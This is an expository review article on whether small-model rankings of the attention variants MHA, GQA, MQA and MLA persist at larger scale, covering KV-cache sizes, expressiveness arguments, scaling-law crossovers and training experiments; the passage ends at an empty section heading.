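# Do rankings of attention variants hold from small to billion-parameter language models?

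## Attention variants and what a stable ranking means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Attention is the part of the transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The original form of attention uses a lot of memory when the model generates text. Researchers have since proposed several attention variants that use less memory but usually predict somewhat less accurately.

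Developers can rarely afford to train a large model with each attention variant, so they usually train small models, rank the variants, and use the best one in the large model. This works if the ranking at a hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) still holds at tens or hundreds of billions. Checking whether it does requires knowing what the variants change and what counts as a stable ranking.

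### Queries, keys, values and heads

Inside a transformer each token is a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which the model updates layer by layer. Write x(t) for the vector of the token at position t. An attention head multiplies these vectors by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ(t) = Qᵢ x(t),  kᵢ(j) = Kᵢ x(j),  vᵢ(j) = Vᵢ x(j)

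The index i numbers the heads. To process token t, head i takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j up to and including t, and divides by √d, where d is the width of the head. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights aᵢ(t, j) that are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average of the values:

oᵢ(t) = Σⱼ aᵢ(t, j) vᵢ(j)

The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value goes into the output. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) describes a full attention layer as several such heads running in parallel, each with its own matrices. The model projects each head's output once more and adds the results together.

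*Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) notes that these formulas don't depend on a token's position in the text. Many models add this information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key then depends on the distance between the two tokens. This rotation affects the design of one of the four variants.

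### Why generation keeps a KV cache

During training, the whole text is available, so the model can process all positions at once. It generates text one token at a time, however, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These don't change once computed, so serving software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, and at each step computes a key and a value only for the newest token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that this removes a lot of repeated arithmetic, but each step now has to read the whole cache from memory while doing very little calculation with it.

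Singh (2026) reports in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that ordinary attention with 16-bit numbers performs about one arithmetic operation for every byte of cache it reads, while an Nvidia H100 processor can perform about 295 in the time it takes to read one byte. Nearly all of the processor's arithmetic capacity therefore sits idle. Serving many users at once lets them share one reading of the model's weights, but the cache must still be read separately for each user because every user's text has its own keys and values.

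The size of the cache follows from a simple product:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × tokens × bytes per number

The factor of two accounts for storing both keys and values. For Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128, Singh gets 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens then needs 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an H100. All four variants change how much the cache stores for each token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

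### The four variants

Multi-head attention (MHA) is the original form, defined by the equations above. Each of the H heads has its own key and value matrices, so the cache holds 2Hd numbers per token in each layer.

Shazeer proposed multi-query attention (MQA) in 2019. All heads keep their own queries but share one key head and one value head:

k(j) = K x(j),  v(j) = V x(j),  the same for every head i

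MQA shrinks the cache by a factor of H, to 2d numbers. Shazeer proposed it to lower the ratio of memory reads to arithmetic during generation. For MHA, that ratio grows like n/D + 1/b, where n is the length of the text, D is the width of the model and b is the number of texts in a batch. A larger batch reduces only the second term. MQA divides the first term by H.

Grouped-query attention (GQA) lies between these two. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, divide the H query heads into g groups and give each group one key head and one value head. Head i then uses

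kₘ(j) = Kₘ x(j),  vₘ(j) = Vₘ x(j),  with m = ⌈i·g/H⌉

where m is the number of the group. The cache holds 2gd numbers. GQA-1 is the same thing as MQA, and GQA-H the same as MHA. Ainslie and colleagues did not train their GQA models from scratch. They took finished multi-head models, averaged the key and value matrices within each group and trained the result for a further 5% of the original training steps. Their results are therefore about converting a model, and they say themselves that they do not know how such a model compares with one that had GQA from the start.

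Multi-head latent attention (MLA) comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which introduced it in its DeepSeek-V2 model in 2024. DeepSeek (2024) sets out the equations in the technical report on the next model, DeepSeek-V3. MLA compresses what it stores and lets every head keep keys and values of its own. A down-projection matrix P first turns the token's vector into one short latent vector, and up-projection matrices then rebuild the keys and values of each head from it:

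c(j) = P x(j)

kᵢ(j) = Kᵢ c(j),  vᵢ(j) = Vᵢ c(j)

Here Kᵢ and Vᵢ act on the latent c(j), where in MHA they act on x(j). Only c(j) has to go into the cache. If the model had to rebuild all the keys and values at every step, however, the saving in memory would come at the cost of a great deal of arithmetic. A rearrangement that engineers call absorption avoids this. Since matrix multiplication is associative,

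qᵢ(t) · (Kᵢ c(j)) = (Kᵢᵀ qᵢ(t)) · c(j)

The model can therefore multiply the query once by the transposed up-projection and compare the result directly with every cached latent. The same works for the values, because Σⱼ aᵢ(t, j) Vᵢ c(j) equals Vᵢ applied to Σⱼ aᵢ(t, j) c(j). *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: absorb the key matrices into the queries, run attention over the latents as if they were the single shared head of MQA, then apply the value matrices to the result. This gives the same output as the longer calculation. During generation, MLA thus reads memory like MQA, although the model is trained with distinct keys and values in each head.

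Rotary embedding gets in the way of this. Let R(t) be the rotation for position t. With rotated queries and keys, the score before scaling becomes

(R(t) qᵢ(t)) · (R(j) Kᵢ c(j)) = (Kᵢᵀ R(t−j) qᵢ(t)) · c(j)

The rotation now sits between the query and the up-projection, and it differs for every cached position j. No single transformed query will serve for the whole cache. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) works through the same obstacle for a related design, which rebuilds keys from cached values. DeepSeek's solution was to split the work. The part of the key that comes from the latent carries no rotation, and a second, short key carries the position:

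r(j) = RoPE(W x(j)),  one vector that all heads share

Each head has a matching short query pᵢ(t), also rotated, and the score is

[qᵢ(t) · kᵢ(j) + pᵢ(t) · r(j)] / √(d + dᵣ)

where dᵣ is the width of the short key. The cache holds c(j) and r(j) and nothing else. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) gives the usual sizes as 512 numbers for the latent and 64 for the rotary key.

We can compare the variants by counting what each one stores for one token in one layer with 32 query heads of width 128.

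| Variant | Calculation | Numbers stored | Bytes at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 2 × 32 × 128 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| GQA-8 | 2 × 8 × 128 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| MLA | 512 + 64 | 576 | 1,152 |
| MQA | 2 × 1 × 128 | 256 | 512 |

MLA's cache is the same size as that of a GQA model with 2.25 groups. The same arithmetic reproduces the figures for real models. DeepSeek-V3 caches 1,152 bytes per token in each of its 61 layers, which gives the 70 kilobytes per token that Zhao and colleagues report. They compare this with 516 kilobytes for Llama-3.1 405B, which uses GQA with 8 key-value heads.

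Larger models generally have more heads, so the same variant can compress the cache by different amounts at different sizes, which complicates every comparison across sizes. The smallest model trained in *Bifurcated Attention* (Athiwaratkun, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) had 12 heads and the largest had 40, so going from MHA to MQA cut the cache twelvefold in the smallest and fortyfold in the largest. Ainslie and colleagues gave this as a reason for preferring GQA in large models, since a developer can raise the number of groups along with the number of heads and keep the proportion constant. Using MQA at every size therefore produces a different series of models from shrinking the cache eightfold at every size, and one series could keep its place in a ranking while the other loses it.

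### Loss, scaling laws and crossovers

The usual measure of prediction quality is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Lower is better. Some papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. In the language-model training runs shown in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024), the loss on the training text stays very close to the loss on held-out text, so it makes little difference which one a developer plots.

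Loss falls with scale in a fairly regular way, and researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law. The basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

C is the amount of training compute, or else the number of parameters or training tokens. L∞ is a floor that no amount of scale gets below, and the second term is the part that scale can reduce. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the reducible part. A more detailed form, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace to work by Rosenfeld and by Hoffmann and their colleagues, separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens T:

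L(N, T) = E + a/N^α + b/T^β

With this version, researchers can distinguish a model that is too small for its data from one that has seen too little data for its size. The distinction matters for ranking because a variant that reduces the model's capacity may hurt performance more in one case than in the other. Both formulas are curves fitted to measurements, so neither is guaranteed to hold outside the measured range.

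The loss gap between two variants is the difference between their losses when something else, say the parameter count, is equal. For MQA and MHA at compute C it is

Δ(C) = L(MQA, C) − L(MHA, C)

which is positive when MHA predicts better. A ranking is stable over a range of sizes and training budgets if the gap keeps its sign throughout that range. A crossover is the scale at which the sign changes. The range belongs to the definition. A ranking that holds from 100 million to 3 billion parameters is a stable ranking from 100 million to 3 billion, and carrying it on to 100 billion is a further inference.

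Scaling laws make it clear what a crossover requires. Suppose two variants follow laws with the same floor and the same exponent, and differ only in A. The gap is then a constant times C^(−α): it shrinks, but it never changes sign. If the floors are equal and the exponents differ, the curves meet exactly once, at

C* = (A₁/A₂)^(1/(α₁ − α₂))

This formula is extremely sensitive to the difference between the exponents. As an invented example, suppose the first variant's reducible loss starts 5% higher than the second's. The first variant catches up at about 200,000 times the smallest run's compute if its exponent is larger by 0.004, but at about 40 billion times if its exponent is larger by 0.002. No affordable series of small runs could distinguish those two cases. Unequal loss floors add a further difficulty, because they alone decide the order in the long run and the floor is the hardest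 quantity to estimate from small models.

Lourie and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a different design choice, whether to place a transformer's normalisation layers before or after each block. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. When they let each design have its own floor, the fitted curves crossed somewhere beyond the sizes they had trained. When they assumed a shared floor for the same measurements, placing the layers before the block stayed ahead.

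Xiao, who described "scaling law crossover" as a general phenomenon, observed a crossing between two training recipes at 200 to 300 exaflops of training compute (an exaflop here is 10¹⁸ operations). Curves he fitted to runs of up to 40 exaflops correctly predicted a crossing but placed it at 4,000 to 5,000 exaflops, more than ten times too high. He concludes that nobody can simply assume a ranking from small models holds in large ones. His three worked cases concern training recipes, though the last also changes part of the architecture. None compares attention variants, so they establish that crossovers happen in language-model training, but not that the ranking of MHA, GQA, MQA and MLA ever changes.

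Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, reports hearing from colleagues that MLA works well only above a certain size, and that GQA seems to do better below about 100 billion parameters. He adds that GQA may be easier to tune. If that is the explanation, scale changes how much careful tuning matters, and a developer who tuned MLA well could find it ahead at small sizes too. This is hearsay, but if the crossover is real, a developer who tested the two at one billion parameters would choose GQA for a larger model in which MLA would have worked better.

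### What the comparison holds equal

A loss gap between two models is meaningful only under a stated matching rule, which defines what is held equal between them. Researchers match variants by parameter count, training compute, number of training tokens, cache size or serving cost, and can rarely match all of these at once.

The 13-billion-parameter models of Athiwaratkun and colleagues show why the rule is needed. They have 40 layers and 40 heads of width 128, for a model width of 5,120. In MHA, each layer's key matrices hold 5,120 × 5,120 parameters in total, and so do its value matrices. MQA reduces each total to 5,120 × 128, which removes about 2.04 billion parameters over 40 layers. The same configuration therefore has 12.85 billion parameters with MHA, 11.17 billion with GQA-8 and 10.81 billion with MQA.

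Replacing MHA with MQA and changing nothing else turns a 13B model into an 11B model. If the MHA model then has the lower loss, part of the gap comes from the attention and part from the missing 2 billion parameters. To compare the variants at equal parameter count, the researcher has to add those parameters elsewhere in the MQA model. Shazeer widened the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Athiwaratkun and colleagues added layers instead, comparing a 12-layer MHA model with a 16-layer MQA model, each with about a billion parameters. Where the parameters go can affect the result. When the same group halved the width of the feed-forward layers in some of their GQA models, the curve of loss against size for those models crossed the curve for the ordinary ones.

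In Shazeer's original experiments, the choice of rule changes which variant wins. He trained language models of 192 million parameters and measured perplexity per word. MHA with 8 heads of width 128 reached 29.9 and MQA reached 30.2, so at equal parameter count MHA won by about 0.01 in loss. But this MHA model caches 2,048 numbers per token per layer, and the MQA model only 256. Shazeer also trained four MHA models with fewer or narrower heads that cache 256 numbers as well. Their perplexities ranged from 30.9 to 31.2, so at equal parameter count and equal cache size MQA won by at least 0.02. The first comparison is more relevant to a developer with memory to spare, and the second to one whose serving costs depend on the cache.

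Readers therefore need to know which comparison rule a published ranking uses. A ranking can also be stable under one rule but change with model size under another, because the parameters a variant frees and the cache it saves are different shares of the total at different sizes.

### Order, size and worth of a gap

People discussing whether results from small experiments hold at larger scale tend to conflate three separate questions: whether the variants stay in the same order, whether the gap between them stays the same size, and whether that gap matters relative to the compute or memory saved.

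The order persists if no crossover falls within the range the developer cares about. This is the weakest of the three properties and the easiest to test, but the gap between variants must still exceed the variation between runs that differ only in random seed. A gap of 0.01 from a single pair of runs is not enough to establish this.

Whether the gap between two attention variants shrinks with scale depends on whether it is measured in loss or compute. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), an early large study of translation, language modelling, images and speech, found that changes of architecture shifted the curve of error against data without altering its exponent. If attention variants behave the same way and approach the same minimum loss, the loss gap between them shrinks steadily as models grow, but the weaker variant still needs the same percentage of extra compute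 to catch up. With an exponent of 0.1, a variant whose reducible loss (the part above that minimum) is 1% higher needs about 10% more compute at any scale. Researchers could therefore report the same data as a vanishing gap in loss or a constant percentage gap in compute. The study predates MQA, GQA and MLA, so its finding is only a reasonable first guess about them.

Whether a gap in loss matters also depends on how much money and memory a variant saves, and those savings change with model size too. Ainslie and colleagues note that the cache of a multi-head model grows with the model's width, while its parameters grow with the square of the width. At a fixed text length, reading the cache is therefore a smaller share of the work in a larger model, and a variant that shrinks the cache saves proportionally less. Longer texts increase that share, and with it the saving. The variant with the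 lowest loss at every size could thus suit a service that answers short questions but be the wrong choice for one that handles long documents.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues estimate that an MQA model must be about 10% larger than an MHA model to reach the same loss. This lets a developer weigh running a larger model against having a cache many times smaller, at the text lengths and batch sizes the service will handle.

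## What theory predicts about rankings at larger scale

Some of the ranking among attention variants follows from their equations. If one variant can compute every function another can, its best possible loss is at least as low at every model size. Theories of scaling laws address how fast the loss gap between variants shrinks as models grow and whether the ranking can reverse. Both kinds of prediction depend on conditions that real comparisons often don't meet.

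### Variants that contain one another

Take models with the same layers, model width D, number of heads H, head width d and feed-forward layers. Let L* be a variant's best reachable loss, meaning the lowest loss that any choice of weights gives on a fixed distribution of text. The nesting argument has three premises:

1. One can rewrite any MQA model as a GQA-g model by copying its single key matrix and single value matrix into every group. The same copying turns GQA-g into GQA-g′ whenever g divides g′.
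2. One can rewrite any GQA-g model as an MHA model by giving each head its own copy of its group's matrices. GQA is therefore MHA with tied heads: the heads of a group must keep identical key and value matrices.
3. The minimum over a set is never higher than the minimum over a part of that set.

It follows that

L*(MHA) ≤ L*(GQA-g) ≤ L*(MQA)

None of the premises depends on model size, so the order holds at a hundred million parameters and at a hundred billion. But the order is weak, meaning the gap may be zero, and the argument doesn't show how large it is. The argument also doesn't cover group counts that don't divide one another. With twelve heads, for example, GQA-3 has groups of four and GQA-4 has groups of three, so neither is a special case of the other.

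MLA fits into the same scheme if we leave out rotary embedding. The key that MLA rebuilds for head i is Kᵢ P x(j), the same key that an MHA head with key matrix KᵢP would compute. At the same head count and head width, MHA can therefore compute any function that MLA can, so its lowest achievable loss is no higher than MLA's. If a trained MLA model still beats such an MHA model, the cause must be the training, the separate rotary key, or parameters elsewhere in the network.

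The argument fails if a researcher uses the parameters that MQA saves to enlarge another part of the model, as Shazeer did by widening the feed-forward layers. In a common design with 32 heads and Hd = D, the saved parameters are enough to increase the inner width of those layers from 4D to 4.97D. The MHA model cannot reproduce the extra feed-forward units, and the MQA model cannot reproduce the separate keys, so each can represent functions that the other cannot. At equal parameter count, then, the equations don't determine which model ranks higher, and the ranking could change with model size.

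It also fails when training does not find the best weights. Write the loss a developer actually measures as

L(variant) = L*(variant) + ε(variant)

where ε is the amount by which training falls short. MQA finishes ahead of MHA if ε(MHA) − ε(MQA) is larger than L*(MQA) − L*(MHA). Measured gaps between these variants can be as small as 0.01, so a slightly worse learning rate for one of them could be enough. Nobody can compute L* for a real language model, which means that a measured gap never splits cleanly into its two parts.

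### The order at equal cache size

Developers choose GQA or MLA to save memory, so it makes sense to compare them at equal cache size. *TransMLA* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with the same cache per token and the same number of query heads, GQA is strictly less expressive than MLA, and MLA is strictly less expressive than MQA with one very wide head.

The first half of the proof builds an MLA model that copies a given GQA model. GQA with g groups caches 2gd numbers per token, so the MLA model gets a latent of 2gd numbers. Its down-projection P is the GQA key matrices stacked on top of the GQA value matrices, so the latent c(j) is the GQA cache for token j, g keys followed by g values. For head i in group m, the up-projection Kᵢ has an identity block at position m and zeros elsewhere, so Kᵢ c(j) is the key of group m. Vᵢ selects the value of group m in the same way, with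 its identity block at position g + m. The two models therefore give the same output.

The reverse construction fails when there are more heads than groups. An MLA model can fill its up-projections with any numbers, and selector matrices are only a special case. Each head can then blend features from the whole latent into its own key. GQA has only g keys and repeats each for H/g heads, so all heads in a group read the same d directions of a token's vector.

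MQA ranks highest because absorption turns any MLA model into an MQA model with a shared head of width 2gd. But the query and key in an MLA head have only d entries each, so the matrix that relates two tokens in the head's score has rank (the number of independent directions a matrix can distinguish) at most d. In the MQA model, the rank can reach 2gd.

MQA therefore ranks last at equal head width, but first at equal cache size if its head can be widened. However, to match the cache size of GQA with 8 groups of width 128, MQA would need a shared head 2,048 wide, which would make its query matrices 16 times larger than GQA's.

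MLA's advantage over GQA similarly requires extra parameters, because the theorem matches cache and head count but not parameter count. When Hd = D, the MLA model in the construction has three times as many key and value parameters as the GQA model it copies, since it keeps matrices of the old size and adds two up-projections. If a researcher offset those extra parameters by shrinking the feed-forward layers, the MLA model could no longer express everything the GQA model can.

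Meng and colleagues state two further conditions. Their proof sets rotary embedding aside, and it leaves the queries uncompressed, while DeepSeek's MLA also compresses the queries. They extend the result to DeepSeek's design by treating the score's two parts separately. The content part is more expressive than GQA, and the rotary part has the form of MQA. This extension is weaker than the theorem because the proof doesn't show how MLA would reproduce the scores of a GQA model with rotary embedding. DeepSeek's rotary key has 64 numbers that all heads share, while a GQA-8 model with rotary embedding typically rotates 128 numbers in each of eight groups.

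Raschka heard from colleagues that GQA does better than MLA below about 100 billion parameters. If the theorem's conditions hold and the cache sizes are equal, a lack of capacity in MLA could not explain such a crossover. The explanation would have to be the training, the parameter count or the handling of position.

### Head width

Narrower heads also save memory, but *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) shows that narrowing can limit which attention patterns a head can produce. If a head's width d is at least the number of tokens n, and the token vectors are linearly independent, then for any pattern of positive attention weights there are query and key matrices that produce exactly that pattern. If d < n, no such matrices exist for some texts and patterns.

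The first part follows from inverting the softmax. The logarithms of the desired weights serve as scores, and because the token vectors are linearly independent, a wide enough head can produce any n × n table of scores. A counterexample proves the second part. If two tokens have vectors of width one, with values 1 and 0, the second token's query is always zero. Both of its scores are then zero, so it must give each token a weight of one half, whatever the head's learned parameters. It cannot, for example, attend 75% to one token and 25% to the other.

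Designers usually divide the model width among the heads, so each head has width D/H and the bottleneck begins once H exceeds D/n. For BERT-Large, a text model of width 1,024 that Google trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens, the threshold is 8 heads. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared versions with 8, 16 and 32 heads, all with 336 million parameters. The F1 score on the question-answering test SQuAD fell from 90.89 with 8 heads to 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32, and accuracy on the inference test MNLI fell from 85.0 to 84.5 and 84.4. These results are consistent with the theorem's threshold, but the drops are small, and three head counts in one model are weak evidence for its exact location.

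This result gives no reason to rank MQA below MHA. Sharing keys doesn't change the width of each head, so the limit on the rank of its scores stays the same. The result is evidence against narrowing the heads to shrink the cache, which agrees with Shazeer's finding that MQA beat MHA models with fewer or narrower heads at equal cache size.

The threshold cannot distinguish today's variants, because a head of width 128 is far below it on a text of 8,192 tokens, whatever the variant or model size. The theorem also assumes that every token attends to every other, as in BERT, while in a model that generates text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Head width can still confound comparisons across model sizes. With sixteen heads, each head is 32 wide in a model of width 512 and 128 wide in a model of width 2,048. If narrow heads hurt one variant more than the others, its rank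 will seem to improve because of scale when the gain comes from wider heads.

### When two scaling curves cross

Expressiveness arguments give an order without a size. Scaling laws give sizes, and with them the possibility of a crossover. Suppose two variants share a floor, and the first starts with 5% more reducible loss at the smallest run but has exponent α + δ against the other's α. In multiples of the smallest run's compute, the crossover formula for a shared floor then becomes

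C* = 1.05^(1/δ)

| Exponent advantage δ | Compute at the crossover, relative to the smallest run |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 11 times |
| 0.01 | about 130 times |
| 0.005 | about 17,000 times |
| 0.002 | about 4 × 10¹⁰ times |
| 0 | no crossover |

Halving δ, the difference in scaling exponents, squares the factor by which scale must grow before the ranking reverses. An advantage of 0.01 would be visible within the range of model sizes in an ordinary scaling study, while an advantage of 0.002 would be too small to matter in practice.

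Measured exponents are far too imprecise for this formula to be used for prediction. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a compute exponent of 0.093 for their transformers. They cite values from 0.092 to 0.106 in work by Porian and colleagues, and 0.154 in work by Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and different text. Refitting the same runs can also change an exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, note that the exponent for training data in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla experiments was 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in a later replication of the fit.

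Some of this error cancels when one team trains both variants on the same text and fits them in the same way, but not enough to locate a distant crossover. Suppose a ladder spans a hundredfold range of compute, with α = 0.1 and a reducible loss of 1.0 for the better variant at the bottom. The crossover comes at 17,000 times the compute of the smallest run if the other variant's exponent is larger by 0.005, and at 200,000 times if it is larger by 0.004. At the top of the ladder, those two cases differ by 0.003 in loss, which is less than a researcher can expect to resolve with one run per point. A predicted crossover far beyond the ladder is therefore useless as a numerical estimate. Nearly equal fitted exponents are also inconclusive. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, fitted exponents of 0.123 and 0.124 to MLA and a more heavily shared version of it, and warn that such similarity doesn't establish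 equal laws in the limit.

"Equal exponents, no crossover" also needs the equal floor. If the first variant has the larger coefficient (A₁ > A₂) but the lower floor (E₁ < E₂), curves with the same exponent cross at

C* = ((A₁ − A₂)/(E₂ − E₁))^(1/α)

With α = 0.1 and coefficients that differ by 0.05, the crossover comes at about 9,500 times the scale of the smallest run if the floors differ by 0.02, and at about 10 million times if they differ by 0.01.

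### Does architecture change the exponent?

Whether rankings can flip at scale thus depends largely on whether changing the attention variant alters the exponent or only the coefficient. Theorists disagree about this.

Liu and Gore argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models. They split the reducible loss into three parts. One falls with the cube root of training time, because the softmax makes learning slow once predictions become sharply peaked. Another falls in inverse proportion to model width, because models pack more features into their vectors than the vectors have dimensions, and the features interfere. The last falls in inverse proportion to depth, because layers average out one another's errors. For a well-proportioned model with N parameters and T training tokens, this gives

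L = c_N/N^(1/3) + c_T/T^(1/3) + L₀

The floor L₀ is the entropy of the text and does not depend on the model. Liu and Gore list attention mechanisms among the choices that change the coefficients. On this view, two attention variants keep the same ranking as long as each variant's coefficients and the number of tokens per parameter stay constant as models grow.

That last condition matters because, under the formula, a ranking can depend on how long the models train. In an invented example, one variant has a c_N 2% higher than another's and a c_T 1% lower. When a developer divides compute optimally between size and data, the two terms are equal, so this variant ranks below the other, but it ranks above when both train on less than an eighth as many tokens per parameter. Two research groups that use different ratios of tokens to parameters could therefore each find a stable ranking over a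 wide range of sizes and still disagree about which variant is better.

The evidence for fixed exponents is reasonable but indirect. Liu and Gore fitted their law to Pythia, a family of eight public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they left the time exponent free in four of the models, the fitted values were between 0.31 and 0.37. They concede that the Pythia results for width and depth are less conclusive, and present the idea that exponents are universal as a hypothesis. Their fits include no controlled comparison of attention variants.

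An older line of theory also attributes the exponent mainly to the data, but for different reasons. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) relates the exponent to the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. In its experiments, switching datasets or adding noise to the inputs changed the exponent strongly. However, this dimension is a property of the trained network's own representation, so the architecture could still have some influence. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) says that current theory only partly explains why data appears to dominate architecture. It adds that none of the analyses it reviews covers the transformer or attention.

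By contrast, *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) derives a case in which architecture does change the rate of improvement. A network must predict the last token of artificial sentences generated from a random grammar with a fixed tree shape. To do so, it has to infer the tree's hidden symbols from correlations between tokens, which weaken exponentially with distance in the tree. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, have access to stronger correlations than transformers do. The theory therefore predicts that their loss falls faster with more data, and training runs confirmed it. The result shows that scaling exponents can depend on architecture, but it is little evidence about which design is better for real text, because the grammar suits convolution by construction.

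Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect on real text, using transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads text one token at a time. After they subtracted the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, as a better exponent would imply. They also trained a "retro" transformer with an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, and its exponent was almost identical to that of the modern transformer.

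These results conflict less than the two positions suggest. The exponent changed when researchers replaced the whole mechanism that carries information between tokens, but hardly changed when they modified components inside a transformer. MHA, GQA, MQA and MLA all take a softmax over every earlier token and differ only in how they form keys and values, so switching between them looks much more like the retro transformer's changes than like switching to an LSTM. The best guess from theory is therefore that the four variants share an exponent and a floor, and that their ranking stays the same at larger scale if the models keep the same proportions. This guess relies on analogy, because none of the components that Gundlach and colleagues reverted concerns keys and values. It also assumes that each variant stays the same as models grow, which is not quite true of MQA when larger models have more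 heads.

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) shows how the guess could be wrong. It models the task as a list of independent components, where the j-th most important contributes j^(−b) to the loss until the network learns it. The components a network can never represent set its floor, and the order in which it learns the rest sets its exponent. A network that learns them strictly by importance has exponent b − 1. If a network instead leaves gaps, so that with N components learned the unbroken run from the top of the list is only about N^ρ long, its exponent can lie anywhere from ρ(b − 1) to the smaller of b − 1 and ρb. For b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the range is 0.15 to 0.40, even among networks that can represent the same components. If sharing keys delayed the learning of some important patterns more and more as models grew, MQA would have a worse exponent than MHA despite an equal floor. The model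 is highly idealised, and Wang does not apply it to attention variants.

### Which weights training finds

Wang's model points to the gap in all of these arguments. Expressiveness theorems prove that good weights exist, but not that training will find them from a random start in a limited number of steps. For example, an MLA model can use selector matrices to copy any GQA model of equal cache size, but gradient descent has no particular tendency to produce them.

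Tuning adds to the uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could shrink the differences they measured or even change the exponents. They give the example of SGD, a simple optimiser. Researchers long thought it was inferior to Adam for training transformers, but a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings. A ranking of attention variants could also change with better tuning if one of them is harder to tune.

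Ainslie and colleagues found that the same architecture behaved differently depending on where training began. They trained several MQA versions of T5-Large, a text-to-text model from Google, from scratch. The loss spiked often during pre-training, and the models diverged as soon as they were fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. MQA models converted from trained MHA models were more stable, although their results still varied a lot between runs.

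## Experiments that train the same attention variants at several sizes

If MHA, GQA, MQA and MLA share an exponent and a floor, as theory suggests, their order should stay the same as models grow. Researchers can test this most directly with a scaling ladder, in which they train every variant at several sizes with one recipe and check whether the ranking by loss changes. Two such ladders produced different rankings. In one, which runs from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, MHA beat GQA and GQA beat MQA at every size. In the other, which covers some of the same sizes, GQA beat MHA throughout, and MLA led GQA at small sizes but lost that lead as the models grew.

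### MHA, GQA and MQA up to 13 billion parameters

Athiwaratkun and colleagues trained one model for each of the three variants at each of four sizes. All the models trained on program code, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. Their shapes resemble those of OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 models, so larger models have more heads and usually more layers and wider heads. At each size, the three variants had the same batch size, number of steps and learning rate. The token counts below are calculated from the number of steps, batch size and sequence length.

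| Size | Parameters in billions (MHA / GQA / MQA) | Query heads | GQA groups | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter (MHA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.125 / 0.115 / 0.112 | 12 | 4 | 210 billion | about 1,680 |
| 672M | 0.672 / 0.592 / 0.578 | 20 | 4 | 105 billion | 156 |
| 2.8B | 2.878 / 2.501 / 2.444 | 24 | 4 | 210 billion | 73 |
| 13B | 12.852 / 11.174 / 10.807 | 40 | 8 | 210 billion | 16 |

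The three models in each row differ in parameter count, so the group compared curves instead of single models. For each variant, they plotted loss on a held-out 0.1% of the data against parameter count and joined the points. They then compared the variants at equal parameter count, where theory does not determine their order. MHA had the lowest loss, followed by GQA and then MQA, and the curves never crossed.

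The group estimated that MQA needs about 10% more parameters than MHA, based on the horizontal distance between the two variants' curves, which averages a factor of 1.104. For GQA, the increase was below 10%.

We can use this factor to separate the effect of losing parameters from the effect of sharing keys and values when simply replacing MHA with MQA. In the 13B configuration, the swap reduces the model from 12.9 to 10.8 billion parameters, and an MQA model of that size predicts about as well as an MHA model of 9.8 billion. The swap therefore worsens prediction about as much as shrinking the original model to 9.8 billion parameters. On a logarithmic scale, the missing parameters account for nearly two thirds of that reduction, and sharing keys and values accounts for the rest.

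Athiwaratkun and colleagues also tested the models' ability to write programs, using multilingual HumanEval and MBXP, two benchmarks that run each generated program against tests. They averaged the pass rates over 13 programming languages. The three variants ranked in the same order as they did by loss, which makes it less likely that the order depends on using loss as the measure. But both sets of results came from the same trained models, so their agreement can't show whether the order was due to luck in training.

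They also considered whether MHA leads because of how parameters are distributed. Shrinking the key and value matrices leaves a larger share of the parameters in the feed-forward layers, and that imbalance might hurt MQA. They tested this with the GQA models whose feed-forward layers they had halved in width. The curve for those models crossed the curve for ordinary GQA models, so changing the balance helped at some sizes and hurt at others. They conclude that the imbalance cannot by itself explain an order that held at every size.

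### How much the unbroken order proves

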